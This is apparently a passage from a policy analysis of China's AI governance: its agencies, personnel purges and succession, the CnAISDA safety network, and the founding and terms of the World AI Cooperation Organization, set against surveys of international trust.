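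Companies in China must already follow the Cyberspace Administration's AI regulations, and since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has included a general article on AI. Separate regulations are easier to revise than a statute, which suits a fast-moving technology. But this flexibility also means that foreign governments have no single law they can expect Chinese agencies to follow for a decade.

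The legislature moved much faster on an international commitment. It ratified the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November 2026, three days after Wang Ruomeng spoke, according to People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That was less than four months after the signing. The Chinese system can act quickly when the leadership wants something and no ministry stands to lose by it. A general AI law is harder because it would have to settle which ministry has the final say.

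### The end of zero-COVID

China's AI policy usually shifted over months, and drafts gave some warning, but its pandemic policy changed in weeks. For nearly three years the government had tried to stop every outbreak of COVID-19 with mass testing, quarantine centres and lockdowns. Xi defended the policy at the Party Congress in October 2022. On 10 November the party's top leaders again vowed to stick to it "unswervingly", but they eased some rules the next day. People protested in several cities at the end of November, and on 7 December the government dropped most testing requirements and let people with mild infections stay at home.

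Hospitals had little time to prepare. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster shot. Local officials had spent years building quarantine centres that they suddenly had no use for. Foreign governments hurried to decide whether to test travellers from China.

Anyone who relied on official statements in November to predict the future of zero-COVID would have been wrong by Christmas. An observer who watched the economy, the protests and the spread of the more contagious Omicron variant might have guessed that the policy could not last, but not when it would end. Xi Jinping had closely identified himself with zero-COVID and was still in power when it ended, so stable leadership did not keep the policy in place. This suggests that *h*, the chance in the worked comparison above that a ruler reverses himself, may stay low for years and then jump within weeks.

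The lesson for AI diplomacy is limited, because zero-COVID was a domestic policy that Xi had not promised to any other government. The protests and the failing economy also put much more pressure on him than any AI agreement is likely to. But a serious AI accident in China could create similar pressure, and partners might again get little warning of how Beijing would respond.

### Who makes AI policy, and who speaks for it

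Several parts of the party and the state share responsibility for AI.

| Body | Role in AI |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Coordinated the 2017 plan; deals with research and its ethics |
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes and enforces rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots |
| National Development and Reform Commission, the planning commission | Steers investment and AI Plus; now the main public voice on the AI law |
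| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Works on standards and with companies |
| Foreign ministry | Wrote most of the international position papers; took the lead in the 2024 Geneva talks |
| Commerce ministry | Runs export controls and takes part in trade talks with Washington |
| Party commissions on cyberspace, foreign affairs, and science and technology | Set the direction that ministries follow |

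The party commissions matter because they outrank the ministries. Xi chairs the ones on cyberspace and foreign affairs. The Cyberspace Administration also serves as the cyberspace commission's office, and Wang Yi runs the foreign affairs commission's office. In March 2023 the party added a commission for science and technology and took some functions away from the science ministry, which had already lost its lead role on AI.

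Outsiders can follow some of these changes through the order in which agencies sign new rules. Singer and Sheehan explain that this order reflects the agencies' influence and affects budgets and careers. The planning commission signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the Cyberspace Administration and ahead of five other bodies. The commission's rise gave officials responsible for economic growth more say over how strict the rules should be.

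In her article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Hine sees this as a move from "fragmented authoritarianism", in which agencies pursue separate policies, to a more centralised approach. Policy may be moving in that direction, but agencies' responsibilities still overlap. On 17 July 2026, during the Shanghai conference, the planning commission and other departments issued a cooperation plan covering eight areas, including AI ethics, according to People's Daily's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026). People's Daily's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that another plan, entirely about AI ethics, appeared the same day under the industry ministry's guidance. A foreign official who wanted to follow up on ethics would have had to ask which office was responsible.

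The officials who represent China on AI have varied just as much. A vice-minister of science attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, foreign ministry officials led the delegation to Geneva in 2024, and a vice premier went to Paris in February 2025. Premier Li Qiang proposed the new AI organization that July, and Xi opened the Shanghai conference a year later. Their message has changed less. Their rising rank suggests that AI diplomacy has become more important to the leadership, which should make it easier to get ministries to cooperate.

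Responsibility for the AI talks with Washington has also shifted within the Chinese government. In earlier talks, the science ministry, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the industry ministry had only supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing seemed to treat AI much like climate, as a technical subject that could also help stabilize the whole relationship. Singer and Sheehan think Beijing's choice of delegates hurt the Geneva meeting, because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss safety but met diplomats with other priorities.

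China's foreign ministry still announced the new AI dialogue with the US in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. But the dialogue began that September through the channel used for trade talks, with Vice Premier He Lifeng leading the Chinese side, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026).

Washington may have caused the move, so it may not mean much. Reuters had reported in July, according to Quartz (2026), that Bessent would lead the American side, and He Lifeng was already his usual counterpart. The choice has some advantages. He Lifeng sits on the Politburo, so he far outranks the diplomats who went to Geneva, and he ran the planning commission until 2023, so he knows one of the agencies that would have to carry out an agreement. Trade negotiators can also offer concessions the other side values, such as on tariffs,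 chips or minerals. But they have an incentive to use AI safety as leverage on other issues, and they are no more likely than diplomats to know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

### A safety institute without inspectors

Some of the people in China who know how to test models belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews.

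A group of well-connected Chinese scholars wanted a Chinese AI safety institute after Britain and the United States announced theirs at Bletchley. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks it meant. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute, and several websites appeared for supposed national institutes. CnAISDA's founders introduced it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. They had joined existing institutions into a network rather than choosing one of the competitors. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry.

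CnAISDA has little authority of its own. Its main job is to represent Chinese experts abroad and advise the government at home. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff or budget, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website existed only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in its Chinese name.

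Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promotes the network, has said that it began "with government support", but the government has not made clear which ministry backs it. Singer and colleagues suggest that the planning commission may back it.

CnAISDA's members can do more than the network itself. Several already test AI models, including to see whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals. An industry alliance under the industry ministry has also collected safety commitments from 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. A foreign institute could therefore learn a great deal from CnAISDA's members, but CnAISDA could not promise that a Chinese company would delay a dangerous model. American law is also an obstacle, because Washington has put the Beijing Academy on its trade blacklist.

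The network's weakness may make it more durable, because most of its leading figures are professors and a reshuffle of ministers would not necessarily remove them. The scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan had spent years warning international forums about extreme AI risks before the network existed. Foreign scientists can expect to meet the same people next year, but foreign ministers can be less sure that their Chinese counterparts will still be in office.

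### Ministers and generals who disappear

Qin Gang became foreign minister in December 2022 and disappeared from public view the following June. In July a foreign ministry spokesman said Qin would miss a regional meeting for health reasons, but the ministry left the remark out of its published transcript. China called off a visit by the European Union's foreign policy chief without explanation. On 25 July 2023 the legislature removed Qin and gave the job back to Wang Yi, his predecessor.

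His case is one of many since 2023. The table separates what the authorities have announced from what foreign media and commentators have reported.

| Official | What the authorities announced | What remains unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Qin Gang, foreign minister | Removal in July 2023; resignation from the party's Central Committee a year later | An affair while he was ambassador in Washington |
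| Wei Fenghe and Li Shangfu, successive defence ministers | Expulsion from the party for bribery, June 2024 | Whether the charges were the main reason |
| Liu Jianchao, head of the party's office for relations with foreign parties | A new head of the office, September 2025 | Detention that July after a trip abroad |
| Admiral Miao Hua and General He Weidong, members of the Central Military Commission | Expulsion with seven other officers, October 2025 | Rivalry between military factions |
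| Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, also on the commission | An investigation, January 2026 | A leak of nuclear secrets to the United States; a plot against Xi |

Six officers joined Xi on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, in October 2022. By the end of January 2026, he had removed five of them or placed them under investigation. The purges also reached the industry ministry, which deals directly with AI. The government replaced Xiao Yaqing as minister in 2022 after an investigation, and replaced his successor, Jin Zhuanglong, in 2025 after Jin had been out of public view for weeks.

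Rumours about these cases have been unreliable. In November 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Dong Jun, who had become defence minister after Li, was under investigation too. Nearly a year later he was still in office and met his American counterpart in Malaysia. In the summer of 2025 overseas commentators claimed that Zhang Youxia had taken control of the army and was pushing Xi aside. Six months later the defence ministry announced it was investigating Zhang. The army's newspaper accused him and Liu Zhenli of undermining Xi's authority over the military. That accusation supports the idea of a political conflict but does not show what the conflict was about.

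There is no good evidence that any removal changed a Chinese position on AI. Three months after Qin's removal, China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which repeated themes from papers written before he took office. China proposed its new AI organization in the same month that Liu Jianchao reportedly disappeared, and founded it a year later. Chinese diplomats kept their narrow definition of a banned weapons system while two defence ministers were dismissed. China declined to endorse declarations on military AI in September 2024, before most of the generals were removed, and in February 2026, just after Zhang's case became public.

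The only possible real change is the understanding on military AI that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit, ten months after the investigation of General Zhang began. Even if Xi did agree to it, a new bargain between the two presidents would explain it at least as well as the absence of Zhang, who might have objected.

Removals have affected whether officials could meet. The United States sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 over Chinese purchases of Russian weapons, and China would not let him meet the American defence secretary in 2023 while the sanctions were in force. Dong Jun, his successor as defence minister, was not under sanctions and met the secretary in May 2024. In this case a purge made diplomacy easier, although the leaders' agreement to resume military talks had already helped.

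An official who has watched his superiors disappear may avoid foreigners, stick to approved phrases and refuse to explore a compromise that could later look disloyal. This damage is harder to see than a changed position. A negotiator might notice only that his counterparts had become less willing to talk between meetings.

### Who comes after Xi?

The party will hold its next congress in 2027, probably in the autumn, when Xi will be 74. He can take a fourth term as general secretary, and no obvious heir has emerged.

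Foreign governments used to have more warning of who would lead China next. Xi joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, in 2007 and became vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission in 2010, two years before he took power. Hu Jintao had followed a similar path. No civilian has held that vice-chairmanship since Xi gave it up. If the party returned to the old pattern, a successor due to take power in 2032 would join the Standing Committee in 2027, giving foreign governments five years to get to know him.

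An old custom required leaders aged 68 or older to retire at a party congress. Ding Xuexiang is the only one of the six men serving with Xi on the Standing Committee who would be young enough to stay on at the next one. Ding heads the new party commission on science and technology, so his promotion would put someone with AI policy experience near the top. But the custom is a weak guide to who will stay, because Xi has ignored it for himself and, in 2022, for Wang Yi, then 69, and Zhang Youxia, then 72.

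Xi may prefer not to name a successor, because officials would start to court that person and might follow him instead of Xi. Without a successor, China's policy would be clearer to AI partners in the short run but riskier later. If Xi named one, outsiders could ask what he thought of existing agreements. If Xi died in office without naming one, the vice-president would become head of state under the constitution, but nobody would automatically take over the more powerful party post. The Central Committee would have to choose someone from the Standing Committee, perhaps after a struggle that left little time for a dialogue on AI.

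An American man of 73 has roughly a one-in-seven chance of dying within four years, and Xi presumably has better medical care than most. In the worked comparison above, the ruler lost his advantage when the chance of succession reached one in three, which is well above that figure. But the one-in-seven figure covers only death, and Xi could also leave office through illness, retirement or removal.

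### Can plans and old hands carry the policy?

Those who see China as the steadier partner can reply that its policy rests on party plans as well as on Xi. The State Council's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 stayed in place through all four of Singer and Sheehan's periods, and every change of minister happened under that goal and the five-year plans. The aid projects Xi announced in Shanghai can also continue without him, because officials can write them into their budgets.

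Experienced officials also help keep China's diplomacy consistent. Wang Yi has been foreign minister for all but seven months since 2013. He was running the party's foreign affairs office when Qin disappeared, so foreign governments still had a familiar person to deal with. He Lifeng likewise stayed in economic policy when he moved from the planning commission to the trade talks.

This explains well why China's positions have stayed so similar, but it gives less assurance that China will be a reliable partner. The plans mostly set goals for building and using AI, which few Chinese officials oppose, and contain no equally firm target for restraining AI laboratories. The general AI law was also in official plans, but after more than three years the government has not submitted a draft to the legislature.

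Xi and Wang, both long-serving, might also leave within the same few years, since Wang is 73 and only a few months younger than Xi. Their successors would inherit plans for spreading AI but would lose the two men's knowledge of what they had privately told the Americans about military AI. A published agreement would be easier to pass on than those private conversations.

Even when China's leaders stay in place, some commitments depend on the officials below them. An alert channel needs an official who will answer at any hour and admit to Washington that a Chinese laboratory has had an accident. After seeing so many senior colleagues removed from office, that official may decide to wait for permission.

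## China's response to Western reversals and how other countries see it

Even if Chinese officials carry out Beijing's promises to other countries, those countries may ask why Beijing made them. Critics say China makes its offers when Washington leaves an opening, so China may offer less once the opening closes. The dates of China's main AI proposals allow a partial test of this claim.

### Proposals before and after the American reversal

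If China is an opportunist, it should make proposals after Western governments withdraw and lose interest when they return. If it has a settled strategy, its aims should predate the Western reversals, and it should pursue them just as hard while Western governments are active. Well-timed announcements fit both explanations, because a government with a long-term plan will also announce it when conditions are favourable.

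| Date | What China did | What Western governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative | Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before; Britain was about to host the Bletchley summit |
| 1 July 2024 | China won UN approval for its resolution on AI capacity-building | Washington had led a UN resolution on AI in March |
| September 2024 | China published a plan to help developing countries with AI | Washington announced a programme of its own the same week |
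| 26 July 2025 | China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Washington had published its AI Action Plan three days before |
| 16 July 2026 | WAICO's first members signed its founding agreement | Washington was preparing for AI talks with Beijing |

China took the first three steps before Trump returned to office, while Biden's officials were pursuing their own AI diplomacy. American absence therefore cannot explain those steps, though rivalry might. In September 2024, at the UN General Assembly's annual meeting, Secretary of State Blinken announced more than $100 million in commitments from American technology companies to help developing countries use AI. Wang Yi presented China's plan in New York the same week.

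The new American chip controls probably had little to do with the 2023 initiative. Xi announced it at a long-planned forum in Beijing marking ten years of the Belt and Road. Officials can hardly have written a set of worldwide principles overnight, and they had been complaining about technology controls since at least 2021. The Bletchley summit two weeks later is more likely to have influenced the timing. Britain had set the agenda there, and the initiative gave Chinese delegates their own text to cite.

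The July 2025 proposal looks more like a reply to the United States. Davutoğlu writes in *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* that the close timing of the American and Chinese documents was "no coincidence" and reflected a struggle over who sets the rules. But she mistakenly calls China's July 2025 action plan by the name of its 2023 initiative, which makes positions China had published 21 months earlier look like an answer to Trump.

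Two official schedules explain much of the coincidence. Trump's order of 23 January 2025 gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, so it was due on 22 July. Shanghai has held its annual AI conference in July in most years since 2020. Chinese officials could therefore see months ahead that the American plan would probably appear around the time of their conference, and they could prepare something to release alongside it. Near-coincidences are also common in such a busy field. If Western governments made ten major AI announcements a year on random dates, a Chinese proposal timed without regard to them would still have about a one-in-three chance of falling within a week of one.

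The change in what China proposed is better evidence of opportunism than the dates of its proposals. While Biden was in office, China offered to support UN discussions about a new institution. Six months after Trump's return, it proposed founding one in Shanghai. China had wanted international AI organizations since 2017, but it chose this faster route over UN discussions when the US was least likely to offer an alternative.

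Beijing also seems to have announced the idea before settling the details. That day's action plan did not mention the organization, and Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* notes that the charter was still undisclosed. A defender could answer that a finished charter would have left other governments nothing to negotiate.

It is harder to test whether China loses interest when Washington returns. The United States agreed in September 2026 to talk to Beijing about AI. The following month, China released a report on two years of work under its 2024 plan for developing countries, and its foreign ministry invited more governments to join WAICO, according to China News Service (2026). The ministry's spokesman said China had kept its word throughout. That is China's assessment of itself, but the work did continue from Biden's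 presidency into Trump's.

Renewed American interest has therefore not slowed China so far. But the Trump administration has returned only to talks with Beijing and still rejects global governance of AI. It hasn't competed for the countries that China is courting through WAICO. The closest test of whether such competition would slow China came in September 2024, when Washington was making offers to developing countries and China made one too.

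### WAICO from proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. He described AI governance as fragmented and called for a framework of rules with broad support, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said the organization would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government.

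No country formally announced its membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization for almost a year, until the signing ceremony, TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. Many governments may have been waiting to see the rules, though Chinese accounts of the conference had described an enthusiastic reception. Xi raised the plan at the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes this as the first time China's top leader had put it to a summit of leaders. Trump had met Xi in Busan two days earlier but flew home without staying for the summit.

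In June 2026 Chinese officials said they were speeding up preparations. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organization as China's response to a call from developing countries to close the digital divide. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing on 16 July, the day before Xi opened the next Shanghai conference.

### Who signed and who stayed out

Either 29 or 30 countries signed that day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that Wang Yi signed for China and that representatives of 29 countries then signed, making their countries founding members. It does not make clear whether those 29 include China.

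Other accounts put the total at 29, including China. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) counts Russia, China and 27 others. *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) gives the same total. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (Xinhua, 2026) also reports 29 signatories and names Wang as the signatory for China.

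TNW counts 12 signatories in Asia and 10 in Africa. It also names Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus. No member of the European Union signed, nor did the United States, Canada or Britain, so at least six of the seven G7 countries are absent. Besides China, the largest economies named in these accounts are Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. The ministry and Xinhua do not name India, Japan or South Korea, but neither lists all the signatories.

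Eight more countries (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37. By 9 November the foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members.

Many more governments have attended China's conferences or backed its texts than have joined WAICO. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations came to Shanghai in July, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). China's 2024 UN resolution had more than 140 sponsors. Even if every WAICO member was among them, more than 100 sponsors had not joined the organization by November. Some may still join, since cabinets and parliaments often need more than a few months to approve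 a treaty.

### What members have agreed to

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organization, created by states through a treaty and accountable to them. The treaty commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes. The treaty also sets out the organization's aims, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership rules, according to a Xinhua report in National Business Daily (2026).

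The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's priority is to help developing countries acquire AI skills and services through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It is also supposed to match countries that have technology with countries that want it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the organization's main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI.

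Harmonized standards could give China influence even without the power to compel other countries. Suppose 38 governments required hospitals to buy AI systems that used the same data format, designed by Chinese companies. A foreign supplier would have to adapt its product or lose those customers.

Chinese officials have stressed that membership involves little else. According to the National Business Daily report, joining doesn't affect a country's cooperation with others and won't place "unnecessary" constraints on how it develops AI. A member can keep buying American chips. WAICO offers little beyond a forum for discussing how to limit the most dangerous AI. Nothing in the official descriptions suggests that it could inspect a laboratory, prohibit a system or punish a member, and it could not bind the leading American companies in any case.

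The official summaries don't cover who will pay for WAICO or how members' votes will count. Both affect whether the organization could outlast Beijing's current enthusiasm. If members owe fixed annual contributions, as they do at the UN, WAICO would have some income even if Beijing lost interest. If China instead pays for nearly everything voluntarily, it could stop the funding without leaving or breaking the treaty.

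China has built an international institution before. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in October 2013, and 21 countries signed a preliminary memorandum a year later. Britain applied to join in March 2015 over American objections, and Germany, France and Italy followed. The bank opened in January 2016 and is still lending.

The bank is the best precedent to suggest that WAICO may last and grow, but it started with much more than WAICO has. Its founders planned for $100 billion in capital and published each member's voting share. China has a little over a quarter of the votes, enough to block major decisions, which need 75%. European governments could see that they would get a say and that their companies could win contracts. WAICO has so far offered rich countries no comparable reason to join.

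Xi announced in July that WAICO had "come into being", before the legal process was complete. On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was still talking about setting up the organization and getting it running (Xinhua Chinese-language service, 2026). He said China had been the first to approve the agreement, which its legislature had ratified three days earlier. Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined, as host governments often do.

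At the session that ratified the agreement, legislators also removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology, according to Xinhua. He was the third person to lose that job since 2022, but the turnover did not stop the ratification.

WAICO's relationship with the UN is still mostly an intention. Chinese officials say the organization will explore cooperation in future. Guterres showed WAICO some goodwill by attending the ceremony, and Caixin (2026) reports that he praised China's open-source models. But he also said the UN would soon propose its own fund for AI development. If that fund gets enough money, poor countries could turn to it for some of the help that WAICO offers.

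### Does opportunism make a partner less dependable?

A government that starts a programme to exploit a rival's absence may still want the programme after the rival returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid programme costs China 8 a year. It brings in 6 a year in lasting benefits, such as new customers for Chinese technology, and another 5 in prestige that lasts only while the United States is absent, for a net gain of 3. If the United States returned, China would lose 2 a year and have a reason to cut the programme. If the lasting benefits were worth 9 instead, China would still gain 1 a year after an American return, and the programme would survive even if China had timed its launch to embarrass Trump.

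By this reasoning, the offers most at risk are expensive ones that bring China little besides prestige. The training places Xi promised in July 2026 are probably safe, because they are cheap and the trainees may go home used to Chinese systems. A promise of large amounts of computing power would be less secure, because advanced chips are scarce in China and its own companies want them.

China's chance to fill a gap left by the West can pass quickly, as it did with COVID-19 vaccines. In 2021, while rich countries were buying up most of the Western supply, China sold or donated more than a billion doses abroad. Its exports fell steeply in 2022, once American and European vaccines became easier to get. Many governments preferred those vaccines and stopped ordering Chinese ones, so the fall does not necessarily mean that China withdrew its offer. A country that wants American AI may likewise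 leave a Chinese programme before Beijing ends it.

Competition can also make offers larger. In 1955 the United States and Britain offered to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, but they withdrew the offer in July 1956. The Soviet Union agreed to help two years later and continued until Egypt completed the dam in 1970. The Western withdrawal gave Soviet leaders an opportunity, but they wanted influence in the Middle East whatever Washington did, so they had reason to keep supporting the project. China similarly wants markets for its technology and support at the UN against export controls, whoever is president of the United States.

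Developing countries can partly protect themselves by asking for things that are hard to take back. According to Caixin, Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional WAICO office, and Cambodia's prime minister asked for broader access to advanced models and computing power. A data centre or a downloaded model will need repairs or updates but remains useful if relations cool, while an annual training programme can stop.

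An agreement that restrains AI laboratories carries a different danger, because China gains nothing, except perhaps a better reputation, from holding back a powerful system while American companies go ahead. Such a promise is therefore more attractive to Beijing if the United States takes part. A Kenyan ministry that accepts Chinese training might worry about what happens when Washington comes back, whereas an American negotiator should worry about what China would do if Washington left. China took advantage of Trump's withdrawal from global AI diplomacy, but that is little evidence of whether it would keep a bargain in which both sides gave something up.

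### Whom other countries trust

Surveys give little sign that people around the world see China as the safer choice on AI. In the broadest survey, *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults in 25 countries between January and April 2025 how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. The sample included more than 28,000 people outside the United States. The figures below are medians across countries, so half the countries had a higher share and half a lower one.

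| Regulator | Median share who trusted it to regulate AI effectively |
|---|---|
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

The EU's lead is partly due to the choice of countries, since nine of the 25 are EU members. The sample is also a poor guide to the governments China is courting. It includes Brazil and Indonesia, which signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, but not Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan or most of Africa. Pew also finished its interviews before the American AI Action Plan and the WAICO proposal, so the results cannot show reactions to either.

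Pew's question is about competence as much as good faith. China's censorship might lead someone to doubt that it regulates AI well, but they could still expect it to deliver the weather-warning systems it has promised. Few respondents can have known much about Chinese or American AI rules, so their general opinion of each country probably shaped many of their answers.

Southeast Asian elites think better of China. Every year, the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, business people and others across the region whether their governments should align with China or the United States if they had to choose. In 2023, 39% chose China. That rose to 50.5% in 2024, then fell to 47.7% among the 2,023 people who answered in January and February 2025. Xi was in power throughout, so his tenure cannot explain the changes. Anger at American support for Israel in the Gaza war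 is a more likely reason for the 2024 increase, especially in Indonesia and Malaysia, where most people are Muslim.

The institute also asks how confident people are that each major power will "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. In 2025 about 47% were confident in the United States and 37% in China. This question does not mention AI, but it comes closer to measuring reliability than the alignment question, which requires a choice that respondents' governments have spent decades avoiding.

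American political polarization may have done more lasting harm to trust in the United States than any one president's decisions. Helen Webley-Brown and Lauren Sukin (2026) studied how domestic politics affects foreign views of American reliability, including its promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons. Public polarization lowers trust whichever party controls the White House or Congress, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*. This fits Myrick's argument that polarization weakens the constraints that once made American commitments credible. The finding also suggests that a future president who rejoined global AI talks would win back only part of the trust, because foreigners could see that the next election might reverse the policy again.

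A government that loses trust in Washington does not automatically trust Beijing. If it doubts both, it can join every organization that admits it, build some AI of its own and avoid depending on either. WAICO's light terms suit that approach. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia by helping countries develop AI skills, and that it "portrays itself" as speaking for those being left behind. The diplomat described an effective campaign but did not say that anyone believed China would keep its word.

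All these surveys measure what people believe about a government, which can differ from how it behaves. Beliefs still affect diplomacy, because a government that nobody trusts will find few partners even if it keeps every promise. But they are a weak guide to which agreements other governments will sign. In the 2025 survey, a large majority of Vietnamese respondents said they would side with the United States if forced to choose, yet Vietnam joined WAICO about a year and a half later.
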